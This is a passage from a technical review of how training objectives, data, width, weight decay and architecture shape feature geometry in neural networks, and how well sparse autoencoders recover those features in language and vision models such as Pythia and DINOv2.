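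Steering also worked better in Dream. In the deepest layer tested, a score combining the effect on the intended concept with the fluency of the text was 0.38 for Dream and −0.02 for Qwen. But Dream received the intervention in each of its 30 rounds of generation, while Qwen received it in a single pass, so the result may reflect how the models generate text rather than the quality of their dictionaries.

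| Comparison | Models | What differs besides the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Chiaburu and colleagues | DINOv2, ViT, SigLIP | training data, width, judge model |
| Olson and colleagues | DINOv2, CLIP, ResNet | training data, architecture |
| Kravets and colleagues | CLIP, I-JEPA, DINOv2 | training data, fit with the language model |
| Parupudi | nineteen text encoders | training data, size, how token vectors are combined |
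| Bangachev and colleagues | text, image, image-text and language models | training data, architecture, active atoms per input |
| Zhou and colleagues | MDLM, SEDD | random seed; both are diffusion models |
| Wang and colleagues | Dream, Qwen; LLaDA, LLaMA | further training, attention pattern, way of generating text |

Better sets of models for such a comparison already exist. Besides the 38 models of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, *Seq vs Seq* (2025) provides five pairs of masked and next-token language models, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair share the same data and training recipe. For images, *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) trained one encoder in four ways with the same data and computing budget: contrastively, with two kinds of caption prediction, and with self-distillation plus masked patches. That set lacks a classifier, and some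 optimiser settings, such as the limit on gradient size, vary with the objective.

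## How much comes from the data, the architecture and weight decay instead?

Nearly all published comparisons between training objectives also change the training data, the network or the optimiser settings. If those factors can rearrange features by themselves, the differences between a classifier and a contrastive model may have little to do with labels or pairs. The most direct test is to keep the loss fixed and vary the other factors.

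### Overlap that helps reconstruction

In the basic toy model, features occur independently, so any overlap between their directions adds noise. Real features occur together. A text that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) kept the toy model's network and squared-error loss but replaced its made-up features with the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words. They represented each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs as a list of zeros and ones showing which of these words it contained. They trained the network, an autoencoder, to compress each list into a few hundred numbers and rebuild the list from them.

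Before the ReLU, the output for word i is

‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ

where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present, wᵢ is its direction and bᵢ is a bias. The first term is the word's own signal, and the sum is interference from other words. Suppose two words always occur together and the network has one dimension. If both have the weight 0.71, each word adds 0.5 to its own output and 0.5 to the other's, so both outputs are correct. The toy model's usual solution, a pair of opposite directions, would give 0 for both. Prieto and colleagues call this helpful overlap constructive interference.

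Most words are only partly correlated, so the network combines constructive interference with filtering. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the autoencoder barely reconstructed it. In real texts it reached an R² above 0.5, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples containing "Beatles". When those surrounding words occurred without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal.

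Related words end up with directions close together because overlap between them lowers the loss. With 200 dimensions, the directions formed clusters for categories such as sports, verbs and proper names. The twelve months formed a circle because January appears in more texts with December and February than with August. The same circle appears in the principal components of the raw word lists before training. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no month's direction was perpendicular to the others.

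The features that are not nearly orthogonal are therefore the ones related in meaning. Clustering is also a poor indicator of how well the network stores each word, since words with an R² below 0.3 clustered by meaning too. An SAE might therefore find a good "astronomy" direction in a network that barely distinguishes between astronomy words.

### The cost in weights

Constructive interference also requires a smaller weight norm than filtering interference does. To filter interference and still pass a lone feature at full strength, the network needs a direction of length about 1 for each feature, so the squared norm of the weights, ‖W‖², is about d for d features.

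The alternative to filtering is to project the data onto its m main directions of variance, where m is the number of dimensions. The matrix P = WᵀW is then a projection, with m eigenvalues of 1 and the rest 0. Weight decay penalizes ‖W‖², which is the sum of these eigenvalues and so equals m however many features there are. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, ‖W‖² is 10,000 with filtering but 200 with projection, which gives each word's direction an average squared length of only 0.02. If the data had only 200 independent dimensions, 2% of a typical word's output would come from the word itself and the other 98% from correlated words.

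Weight decay penalises ‖W‖², so it favours projection whenever a few directions capture most of the data's variance. Consistent with this, the semantic clusters faded when the network had 800 dimensions and came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Projection reduces the penalty but reconstructs words in unusual contexts badly.

Frequent words can avoid the trade-off. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one. The other 5,400 or so presumably fell short of the study's threshold with either decoder. A network trained with one loss can therefore store different features in different ways.

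### The same loss at different widths

A model's width can also change how its feature directions are arranged. Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders on 12 artificial features that had the same circular pattern of correlations as the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, they were perpendicular.

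Width also affects how many features a network stores. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, gave the toy model 10,000 independent features, all equally important and equally frequent, with an average of 50 active at once. Narrow networks divided these interchangeable features into two groups, one with directions of ordinary length and one with directions close to zero. Wider networks stored more of them, until at a critical width they stored all. For n features with E active on average, the critical width grows roughly as

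E log(n/E)

so doubling E from 50 to 100 raises it by about 74%. Unequal frequencies raise it further.

Language models may store every token because they are wide enough for their data. Liu, Liu and Gore tentatively attributed this to cross-entropy, but the toy model also stores every feature under squared error if it is wide enough for the data.

### A circle of months under several objectives

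Prieto and colleagues' main experiments are limited as evidence about other objectives because an autoencoder only copies its input. The researchers also trained a two-layer transformer, using a form of cross-entropy, to predict at each position which words had appeared so far. It developed the same clusters and the same circle. The network and loss function differed from those in the main experiments, but the task was still to report what the input contained.

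Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, provide broader evidence. They found the circle of months in simple word embeddings, in text-embedding models and in large language models, and derived it from the statistics of text. Their theory starts with word embeddings, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. The relevant quantity for words i and j is approximately

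M_ij = log(P_ij/(PᵢPⱼ))

where P_ij is the probability that the two occur close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate frequencies. The embeddings consist of the main eigenvectors of M, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. The circle then follows in three steps:

1. How often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, so each row of the months' part of M is the previous row shifted by one place.
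2. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are sine and cosine waves.
3. Co-occurrence falls off smoothly with the interval, so the slowest wave, with one cycle per year, has the largest eigenvalue. Month t therefore has main coordinates proportional to cos(2πt/12) and sin(2πt/12), which lie on a circle.

Faster waves have smaller eigenvalues and add ripples. For historical years, which do not wrap around, similar reasoning gives a rippled curve.

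Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence containing two month names. The months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate dimension, because many other words vary with the season and link each month to its neighbours.

Finding the months arranged in a circle is therefore not evidence of next-token prediction in particular. But the objective also matters, because it determines which co-occurrences affect the features. Word embeddings use pairs of nearby words. Contrastive image models use pairs of views of the same image, and the matrix that non-negative contrastive learning factors has much the same form as M. A classifier uses pairs of images and labels, so two textures that always occur together affect the loss only through the labels they occur with. Correlated data should produce overlapping features under all four objectives, but the overlaps may differ.

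Some geometry comes from the task. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities occurred only once, so the inputs were uncorrelated, yet the cities' vectors contained a map of the United States. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2% when the researchers kept only the part of the vectors that encodes the coordinates, and to 22.4% when they removed only that part. A network trained on modular addition, also with uncorrelated inputs, formed circles. A circle can therefore reflect either the statistics of the data or a quantity that the task requires, and the shape alone is not enough to tell which.

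### What weight decay decides

Weight decay matters for more than autoencoders, because it favours some solutions over others with the same loss. Suppose two consecutive linear layers together multiply one feature by 4 and another by 1, and both features vary equally in the input. The loss depends only on these totals, so the first layer could multiply the features by 4 and 0.1, and the second by 1 and 10. Between the layers, the first feature would then have 1,600 times the variance of the second. Weight decay favours the split with the smallest sum of squared factors, in which each layer multiplies the first feature by 2 and the second by 1. The ratio of variances is then only 4. An SAE trained between the layers would probably miss the weaker feature in the first case and find it in the second, although the two networks make identical predictions.

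A 2026 workshop paper, *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry*, suggests that such effects can be large. Its experiments used 64 small vision transformers, trained with varied settings on images of traffic signs. Weight decay was the setting with the strongest effect on the SAEs. A matched sweep of weight decay showed a sharp threshold near 0.01. Below it, the SAEs kept reusing the same small set of atoms, and above it the active atoms became diverse. Across all the models, SAEs with more monosemantic atoms and fewer dead ones tended to preserve the classifier's performance better in deep layers.

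The weight decay threshold of 0.01 probably won't carry over to other models. In common optimisers, each step shrinks the weights in proportion to the weight decay times the learning rate, so the threshold should depend on the learning rate. Traffic signs are also an unusually narrow kind of image. And a dictionary that uses many atoms doesn't necessarily contain the right ones.

The result may also be compatible with the bag-of-words experiments, where weight decay made features share directions, even though the two seem to conflict. This study measured the variety of atoms in use, while the bag-of-words experiments measured the overlap between features. A network's features could overlap heavily but have more even strengths, as in the two-layer example, and an SAE might then use more atoms. Neither study tests this explanation.

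If the threshold is even roughly right, two models with the same loss could give very different dictionaries because one had a weight decay of 0.005 and the other 0.05. Liu, Liu and Gore used a similar effect to move the toy model between weak and strong superposition by changing only weight decay. A comparison of objectives that leaves each model at its usual weight decay cannot rule out weight decay as the cause of any difference.

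### Attention as a cause of anisotropy

Image models help separate the effect of the architecture from that of the loss. Godey and colleagues, who attribute anisotropy to self-attention, measured five image networks that they classed as convolutional and found that only ResNet-50 was anisotropic, and less so in its deeper layers. Batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean, may explain why some of the others were isotropic, but ConvNeXt was isotropic without it. DeiT, a transformer, was anisotropic in some layers. Both ConvNeXt and DeiT learn from class labels, so their objective does not explain the difference.

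Still, attention does not make anisotropy inevitable. MiT, the isotropic transformer, combines attention with convolutions, as does CvT, which Godey and colleagues counted as a convolutional network.

Their proposed mechanism can be worked out from the attention formula. Suppose every input vector has the same component b, so that position i has the vector xᵢ + b. The score that position i gives to position j is

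(W_Q(xᵢ + b))·(W_K(xⱼ + b))

where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. Of the four products, two do not depend on j, and they cancel in the softmax. This leaves

(W_Qxᵢ)·(W_Kxⱼ) + (W_Qb)·(W_Kxⱼ)

The second term grows with b and is the same for every i. A large shared component therefore makes all positions attend mostly to the same few keys. This is consistent with the sharper attention that Godey and colleagues saw when they added a shared vector to an untrained block.

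They acknowledge that they did not prove the converse, that sharp attention requires anisotropy. Their evidence also allows for an effect of the objective. Training presumably sharpens attention because this lowers the loss, so two objectives that require different amounts of sharpness could produce different amounts of anisotropy in the same architecture.

### Interpretable atoms in untrained transformers

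The strongest challenge to crediting the training objective comes from untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on four altered versions of each.

| Version | What remains of the training |
|---|---|
| Trained model | everything |
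| Random weights, original token vectors | token vectors and the overall scale of the weights |
| Random weights and token vectors | the overall scale of the weights |
| Initial weights | nothing |
| Noise control | all weights, but each occurrence of a token gets a new random vector |

To score an atom, a language model described it from the texts that activated it most. The model was then given texts with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the atom fired on those tokens. On this test, the trained model and the three randomised versions scored about the same in many settings, while the noise control was close to chance. Measures of reconstruction showed a similar pattern. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider for the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers.

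Random networks can do so well because each token enters the network with its own fixed vector. A linear layer, random or not, gives a sparse sum new atoms but leaves its code unchanged. The SAE can then find an atom for a single word, and a description such as "the word *papers*" is easy to write and apply. When the noise control removes the fixed vectors, the scores collapse. Random layers may even create apparent sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed dense random noise through an untrained two-layer network, SAEs could describe the output with much sparser codes than they needed for the input.

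The features of trained and randomised models still differed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each atom's activity spreads across tokens. In randomised models, most atoms at every depth fired on only one or a few tokens. In the trained model, atoms in later layers responded to more varied tokens, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. Similarly, when Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights, their protein SAEs had atoms for single amino acids but none for biological concepts. So training does create features, but the usual average scores barely reflect them.

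Later work randomised the SAE instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions whose atom directions or activation patterns are constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. So a good score on even a causal test, usually the most demanding kind, may not show that an SAE has learned the right directions.

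### What an untrained control adds

A comparison of training objectives that doesn't also score untrained copies of the networks cannot rule out that most of the difference comes from the input format and the architecture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SAE atoms score 0.80 on a next-token model and 0.70 on a classifier, while untrained copies of the two networks score 0.75 and 0.40. Training then added 0.05 to the next-token model's score and 0.30 to the classifier's, so most of the next-token model's apparent advantage came from the input format and the architecture.

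Claims about geometry need the same caution. A 2025 paper found that categories in a language model's representation space form polytopes, the higher-dimensional counterparts of polyhedra. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues report that random concepts produce the same geometry. This is probably because a few random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so their tips form the corners of a polytope whatever concepts the directions represent.

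Controlled comparisons can also strengthen the case for the objective. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng used the same ImageNet photographs to train 60 SAEs on five image models. The models shared an architecture, ViT-B, but came from four kinds of pretraining. The choice of model explained over 60% of the variation on five of seven measures, and over 90% on three. SAE settings had the larger effect only on reconstruction error. In every configuration, the masked autoencoder's atoms fired in patterns with no more spatial structure than chance, while the other four models' atoms were strongly structured.

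The architecture and the SAE's training images were held constant, so neither can explain those differences. The models' own training data and weight decay still could, but they would also have to explain why only the masked autoencoder falls to chance. The masked autoencoder's result is therefore one of the better candidates for a real effect of the objective.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) also reports that training objectives strongly affected whether two models that represent one set of images similarly do the same for another set. A study that finds little difference between objectives on ImageNet alone may therefore find more on other images.

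### Depth

The loss constrains a middle layer less than the last layer, because later layers can compensate for changes in earlier ones. The input and the architecture may therefore determine more of the geometry in the middle layers, where researchers often train SAEs.

Near the input, atoms in the trained Pythia models are almost as tied to single tokens as those in the randomised versions, and the difference grows with depth. Two atoms that Heap and colleagues sampled at random from the first layer of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 0.01 and 0.05 for spread over tokens, while two from layer 20 scored 0.43 and 0.64. Vision transformers show a similar progression. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues examined 6,600 SAE features from all layers and found a shift with depth from low-level patterns to high-level meaning.

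The objective still affects early layers, although their distance from the loss weakens its constraint on them. When Touchent and de la Clergerie switched a masked encoder to next-token prediction and back, the first eight layers changed far more than a different random seed would have changed them.

Depth can also create false differences between objectives. If one model computes a feature in layer 6 and another computes it in layer 9, dictionaries trained on layer 7 will find it only in the first model, even though both have it. Training SAEs at several depths in each model, and in an untrained copy of each, would distinguish a missing feature from a late one.

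## Which assumptions from language models hold for other models?

An SAE can recover a model's features only if the model stores them roughly as the method assumes. The method comes from work on language models and makes five assumptions: there are more features than dimensions, their directions are nearly orthogonal, few are active at once, each has a single direction, and together they form a flat list of independent concepts. A representation could meet all five assumptions and still be hard to interpret. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that the formal conditions of the linear representation hypothesis do not guarantee dictionary atoms that match human concepts.

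### A dictionary for DINOv2

Fel and colleagues' study of DINOv2 is the most detailed case outside language. The model's self-distillation loss has one part for whole images and another for hidden patches. Each part has its own set of 128,000 learned prototypes and describes the output by how closely it matches them.

Fel and colleagues ran 1.4 million ImageNet photographs through the model, which turns each into 261 vectors: 256 for patches, one for the whole image and four for register tokens. They fitted a dictionary of 32,000 atoms to these 768-dimensional vectors, with an average of eight active per vector, and reached an R² above 88%. They required each atom to be a weighted average of real representations to make the dictionary stable across training runs, although Brzozowski and Chung traced that stability to a shared starting point.

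Whether 88% is enough depends on the task. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, gradually degraded the representations of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Classification and segmentation hardly got worse until R² fell below about 0.8, but depth estimation required about 0.9. If DINOv2 behaves similarly, its dictionary could be missing some information about depth.

### More features than dimensions

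The researchers chose the dictionary's size, so its 32,000 atoms do not show that DINOv2 has 32,000 features. The atoms are spread less evenly over the 768 dimensions than random directions would be.

DINOv2's loss provides more direct evidence, because each of its two output heads scores 128,000 prototypes from a vector of 256 numbers, much as GPT-2 scores 50,000 tokens from a vector of 768. But several nonlinear layers separate these heads from the representation, and users discard the heads after training. The layer the SAE is trained on may therefore hold fewer features than there are prototypes.

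In other kinds of models, it is often uncertain or false that features outnumber dimensions. A ten-class classifier needs only nine directions after neural collapse, and the 143 biological concepts that Simon and Zou matched in ESM-2 would fit in its 320 dimensions. Even in language models, the surplus is certain only at the output, where there are more tokens than dimensions. The evidence for a surplus of internal features comes largely from SAEs, which also produce large dictionaries when trained on randomised transformers.

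### Near-orthogonal directions

Fel and colleagues compared their dictionary with random directions and with an approximation of the ideal packing, in which the largest overlap between any two directions is as small as possible. The atoms started out random and became more coherent during training, so they moved away from the ideal packing. Most pairs still overlapped little, but some atoms formed tight clusters.

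Other atoms were almost exactly opposite, such as those for white and black shirts or for vertical and horizontal lines. One such pair raises the coherence to nearly 1, whereas the classical guarantee for eight active atoms requires it to be below 0.067. In practice, opposite atoms do little harm, because SAE strengths cannot be negative and the two atoms mark the ends of one axis. The clusters are a bigger problem, since a vector that matches one atom in a cluster also scores highly on its neighbours.

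Some of the clustering may come from the SAE. Squared error favors extra atoms along directions with high variance, and averages of real representations tend to lie where the representations are dense. The study can't separate these effects from how DINOv2 arranges features.

Atoms that often fired together were only slightly more similar in direction than others (correlation 0.28). An encoder that can use only eight atoms gains little by picking two that are nearly the same, so similar atoms will rarely fire together even if the model gives related features similar directions. The apparent conflict with Prieto and colleagues' finding that related words share directions could therefore come from the encoder's limit rather than from the model.

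Language models break near-orthogonality too. Their directions for the twelve months form a circle, so neighbouring months overlap heavily.

### Sparse codes

Eight active atoms per vector is very sparse by the standards of language-model SAEs. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B with 64, 128 or 256 active atoms and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. The comparison is only rough because the two models differ in size and the researchers set the sparsity.

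DINOv2 also has features that aren't sparse. Three atoms fire weakly across the entire dataset and indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Every patch has a position, so there is no reason to expect position features to be rare.

The model stores position differently at different depths. Up to layer 8, a linear decoder can identify a patch's exact place in the grid. Its accuracy then drops sharply, and in the final layers the directions that encode position span only about two dimensions, consistent with a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. Position does not explain all of the smooth structure within an image. When Fel and colleagues removed the position information, the patches still formed a connected, low-dimensional set that followed the outlines of objects.

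An SAE can represent a few dense features by keeping some atoms always active, but it handles the massive activations of language models less well.

### What each encoder can detect

When an SAE has no atom for a concept, the model may lack the concept, or the encoder may be unable to isolate it. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes a duality between encoders and concepts. Each encoder restricts the shape of the region where an atom can fire, so using it implicitly assumes that concepts occupy regions of that shape.

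A ReLU atom fires when w·h + b is above zero, so it fires on one side of a flat boundary. So does a JumpReLU atom, which sets scores below a learned threshold to zero. These encoders can give a concept its own atom only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK atom fires only when its score is among the k highest, so the region where it fires depends mainly on the angle of the representation. TopK also uses the same number of atoms for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

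To see why separability matters, suppose six concepts form tight clusters of equal size, five at the corners of a pentagon and one at the centre. If the centre is on the active side of a flat boundary, at least two corners are too. An atom that fires for the whole central cluster therefore fires for at least two others. Its recall is 1, but its precision is at most one third, so its F1 score is at most 0.5.

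Hindupur and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries on two-dimensional clusters, of which those with small vectors were not linearly separable. The best atoms reached an F1 score of 1 for a separable concept but at most 0.5 for an inseparable one. Someone relying on these scores could conclude that the model barely represents the inseparable concept, even though its cluster is just as distinct.

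In the dimensionality example, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space vary along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. Eight perpendicular directions can cover all the variation in the smallest cluster, but a fixed set of eight captures only 8/126, or 6%, of the variation in the largest. The TopK SAE's error fell below 20% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, so at k = 8 it described only the six-dimensional cluster well. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adapted better because they can use more atoms for some inputs than for others.

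Hindupur and colleagues also designed an encoder, SpaDE, that avoids both problems. It assigns strengths according to how close the representation is to a set of learned points, and the strengths always sum to 1. SpaDE scored 1 on both the separable and the inseparable concept. On DINOv2 representations of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, its best atoms detected four of the classes perfectly.

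That test favours SpaDE, because the classes exclude one another and the SAE had only 200 atoms for 768 dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of matching the encoder to the data, and warn that it can split concepts too finely. Because of the duality, an SAE design may suit a classifier's tight clusters better than a contrastive model's spread-out vectors. Using that design to compare the two objectives could then make the contrastive model seem to lack concepts that it has.

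### One direction per concept

Some concepts vary continuously and need more than one direction. Bhalla and colleagues call the curved, low-dimensional shapes that such concepts form in a representation manifolds. An SAE can represent a manifold in three ways:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of atoms covers the whole shape, and their strengths give the position on it.
- Shattering: each atom covers one stretch of the shape, and different stretches use different atoms.
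- Dilution: many overlapping atoms share the work, and no small group is enough.

Capture is provably possible if the manifold lies in k dimensions, the dictionary has k atoms that span those dimensions, the dictionary's coherence is below 1/(2k − 1), and reconstruction is good enough. The proof concerns an ideal decoder rather than a trained encoder, and it uses classical results that allow negative strengths.

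Non-negative strengths make this condition hard to meet. For a circle centred on the origin of a plane, k = 2, so coherence must be below 1/3. With non-negative strengths, it takes at least three atoms in the plane to reach every point on the circle. But among any three directions in a plane, two have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5. An ordinary SAE therefore can't capture this circle with atoms in its plane and also meet the theorem's condition.

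Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B represents days of the week, years, colours, ages and temperatures as curved shapes. These shapes affect the model's output. Gradually moving a representation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the predicted tokens smoothly.

None of the five SAE designs tested captured the shapes compactly. Adding atoms kept improving the reconstruction of a shape until there were well more atoms than the shape has dimensions, a sign of dilution. Among the atoms for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so fired on every tenth year, while others responded to the decade. The assumption that each feature is a single direction therefore fails in language models too.

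The atoms that describe one manifold are hard to group by direction, because those that cover distant parts of it may point in quite different directions. Statistics on which atoms tend to fire together or separately distinguished the groups for colours, days and temperature much better than cosine similarity did. They also revealed an unexpected group that tracked measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

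For image models, *Structuring Sparsity* replaces single atoms with blocks of several directions. The encoder selects a few blocks, and the coordinates within each block can be positive or negative. A block's overall strength shows whether a concept is present, and its coordinates show which version.

The clearest example is InceptionV1, a classifier with well-known neurons for curves. Individual neurons and SAE atoms each responded to a narrow range of orientations, whereas a single block of 16 directions stayed active at every orientation. As a curve turned through 360°, the block's output traced a closed loop. A component that completes one cycle per turn accounted for 59% of the variance, one with two cycles for 18%, and one with three for 12%. The two-cycle component is the same for a curve and its 180° rotation, which may explain why some neurons respond similarly to both.

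Fel, Jacobs and colleagues found that in DINOv3, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they had room for 16. Blocks nearly always reconstruct better with more dimensions, so the levelling off near three is more informative than the use of more than one. They also rendered twelve 3D models under a moving sun and found a block whose strength followed the amount of light on each of them.

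Listing which blocks are active also takes fewer bits than listing individual atoms. Listing 32 active atoms out of 32,768 takes about 362 bits, while listing 8 active blocks out of 8,192, with four directions each, takes about 89. This saving helps only if the directions in a block belong together, since otherwise reconstruction suffers. In DINOv3, the total description, including the remaining error, was shortest with two to four directions per block.

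These results are strong evidence that some visual concepts need several directions, but not that blocks suit every model. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit language or video poorly. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) improves blocks for images by using objects in the images to guide the blocks' training.

It is also unclear whether linear methods can read the features of masked autoencoders at all. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) measured how well decoders could read geometric information from individual layers. Up to layer 11 of DINOv2, a linear decoder did nearly as well with eight dimensions as with the full representation. In models trained by masked reconstruction, a nonlinear decoder did substantially better than a linear one at most depths. However, the nonlinear decoder also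 combined information from neighbouring patches, which may explain part of its advantage.

### Mixtures of archetypes

Fel and colleagues propose that DINOv2 builds its representations from points instead of directions. Under their Minkowski representation hypothesis, the model has several groups of landmark vectors, called archetypes. A few groups are active at a time. Each active group contributes a weighted average of its archetypes, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, and the representation is the sum of these averages.

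For example, a patch might be 0.8 "rabbit" and 0.2 "cat" in a group for animals, plus 0.6 "left" and 0.4 "right" in a group for position. The strength of "rabbit" cannot exceed 1 here, whereas it has no upper limit in an ordinary sparse code. A concept is therefore a bounded region around an archetype. This would explain why steering a model too far along one direction often stops working.

Attention and DINOv2's training loss each give a reason to expect such a structure. The softmax in an attention head produces weights that sum to 1, so the head outputs a weighted average of vectors, and a layer adds up the outputs of several heads. This argument applies to every ordinary transformer, whatever its objective, although a full representation also includes the outputs of other kinds of layer. The second reason is specific to DINOv2, whose loss compares outputs for whole images with one set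 of prototypes and outputs for hidden patches with another. The study doesn't test whether attention or the loss matters more.

Fel and colleagues report three pieces of preliminary evidence for the hypothesis. One is that straight lines between two representations quickly leave the region where real representations lie, while paths that move between neighbouring representations stay close to it, partly because they consist of real data points. A sum of convex sets is itself convex and contains every straight line between its points, so the straight-line result fits the hypothesis only if different inputs activate different groups or if real data fill the convex region unevenly.

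Another test fitted ten archetypes to each image separately, and their weighted averages reconstructed the patches more accurately than the SAE did. But mixtures of ten points lie in a nine-dimensional flat space, so principal component analysis with nine components would reconstruct the patches at least as well. The result therefore shows that the patches of one image vary along few dimensions, but doesn't establish that they are mixtures. The remaining evidence is that archetypes form groups that are active together, but this pattern appears after clustering, which tends to make such groups more apparent.

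Even if the hypothesis is true, the representations alone don't determine the groups. For example, a square with sides of length 2 is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment of length 2, but also of two squares with sides of length 1. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to choose between such decompositions. Until someone does this successfully, the hypothesis is a plausible but not established description of DINOv2.

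### A flat list of independent concepts

SAEs assume that no atom in the dictionary depends on any other, but many concepts are nested. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions, and every dog activates both at strength 1. An SAE can represent a dog with two atoms, for a sparsity penalty of 2, or with one combined atom at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. The penalty favours the combined atom, and the "animal" atom then doesn't fire for dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption.

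*From Flat to Hierarchical* tests whether SAEs can recover such a hierarchy. It assumes conditional orthogonality, which requires directions to be perpendicular only if they belong to different levels. For example, the directions for "dog" and "cat" may overlap, but both must be perpendicular to the direction for "animal". The synthetic data contain 11 top-level concepts, three of which have three children each, for a total of 20 concepts.

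When sibling features overlapped little, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged children with their parents. A Matryoshka SAE, which learns general features before specific ones, kept the levels apart but introduced spurious negative overlaps between siblings. Only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered the relationships between and within levels. It can select "animal" first and then detect "dog" in the residual. It also made errors when siblings overlapped strongly.

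On real image models, matching pursuit also combined its atoms in more varied ways than other SAEs did. Neither this nor its better reconstruction proves that the models store concepts in a hierarchy. The paper's evidence that levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular comes from language models, where random directions would be nearly perpendicular too.

There is better evidence that concepts in neighbouring patches depend on one another. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* points out that shuffling an image's patches leaves an ordinary SAE's loss unchanged. But in DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predict its representation better than as many random patches from the same image do. The paper's Spatial-SAE splits the code into one part that neighbouring patches should share and another for local details.

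With a TopK encoder, this raised the F1 score for matching annotated objects and regions from 57.5% to 65.4% of a linear probe's score. It also made reconstruction worse, mostly for fine spatial detail. The same problem probably affects language models, since tokens in a text also depend on their neighbours.

DINOv2's atoms also form groups by task. Fel and colleagues trained linear decoders for three tasks and measured each atom's importance as its average strength times its effect on the decoder's output. The classification decoder used many atoms, perhaps because it had the most outputs, while the segmentation and depth estimation decoders used fewer. The 100 most important atoms for each task were more similar to one another than randomly chosen atoms were.

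For segmentation, the top 50 atoms all responded to the edges of objects. For depth, most of the important atoms responded to perspective lines, shadows or changes in texture. Classification often relied on unusual atoms that fire everywhere except on the object. In a photograph of a rabbit, such an atom fires on the surroundings but stops firing if the rabbit is masked. A map of where it fires would wrongly suggest that the classifier relies on the background.

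### Status under each objective

Self-distillation has its own column in the table because masked patches are only one part of DINOv2's training.

| Assumption | Next-token prediction | Classification | Contrastive learning | Masked prediction | Self-distillation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More features than dimensions | Holds at the output; likely inside | Fails with few classes; holds at the output with more classes than dimensions | Plausible; no direct count | Holds at the output for text; unproven for proteins and pixels | Holds for prototypes; unproven inside | Strong for outputs, weak for hidden layers |
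| Near-orthogonality | Fails for related concepts | Holds when all class vectors fit in a simplex; can fail otherwise | Fails for some image and text directions of the same concept | Little evidence | Fails for clustered and opposite atoms | Moderate; depends on the SAE |
| Sparsity | Partly holds; some dense directions | Extreme after collapse | Compatible with good performance in Sparse CLIP | Plausible for proteins; unclear for pixels | Mostly holds; position is dense | Moderate at best, because researchers usually impose it |
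| Single directions | Fails for days, years and colours | Fails for curves | Fails for months in text-embedding models | Doubtful for pixels | Fails for many visual concepts | Strong for particular concepts, weak for how many |
| Flat, independent list | Fails for concepts that vary continuously | Fails, since classes exclude one another | Little direct evidence | Little direct evidence | Fails across neighbouring patches | Strong for neighbouring patches, weak for hierarchy |
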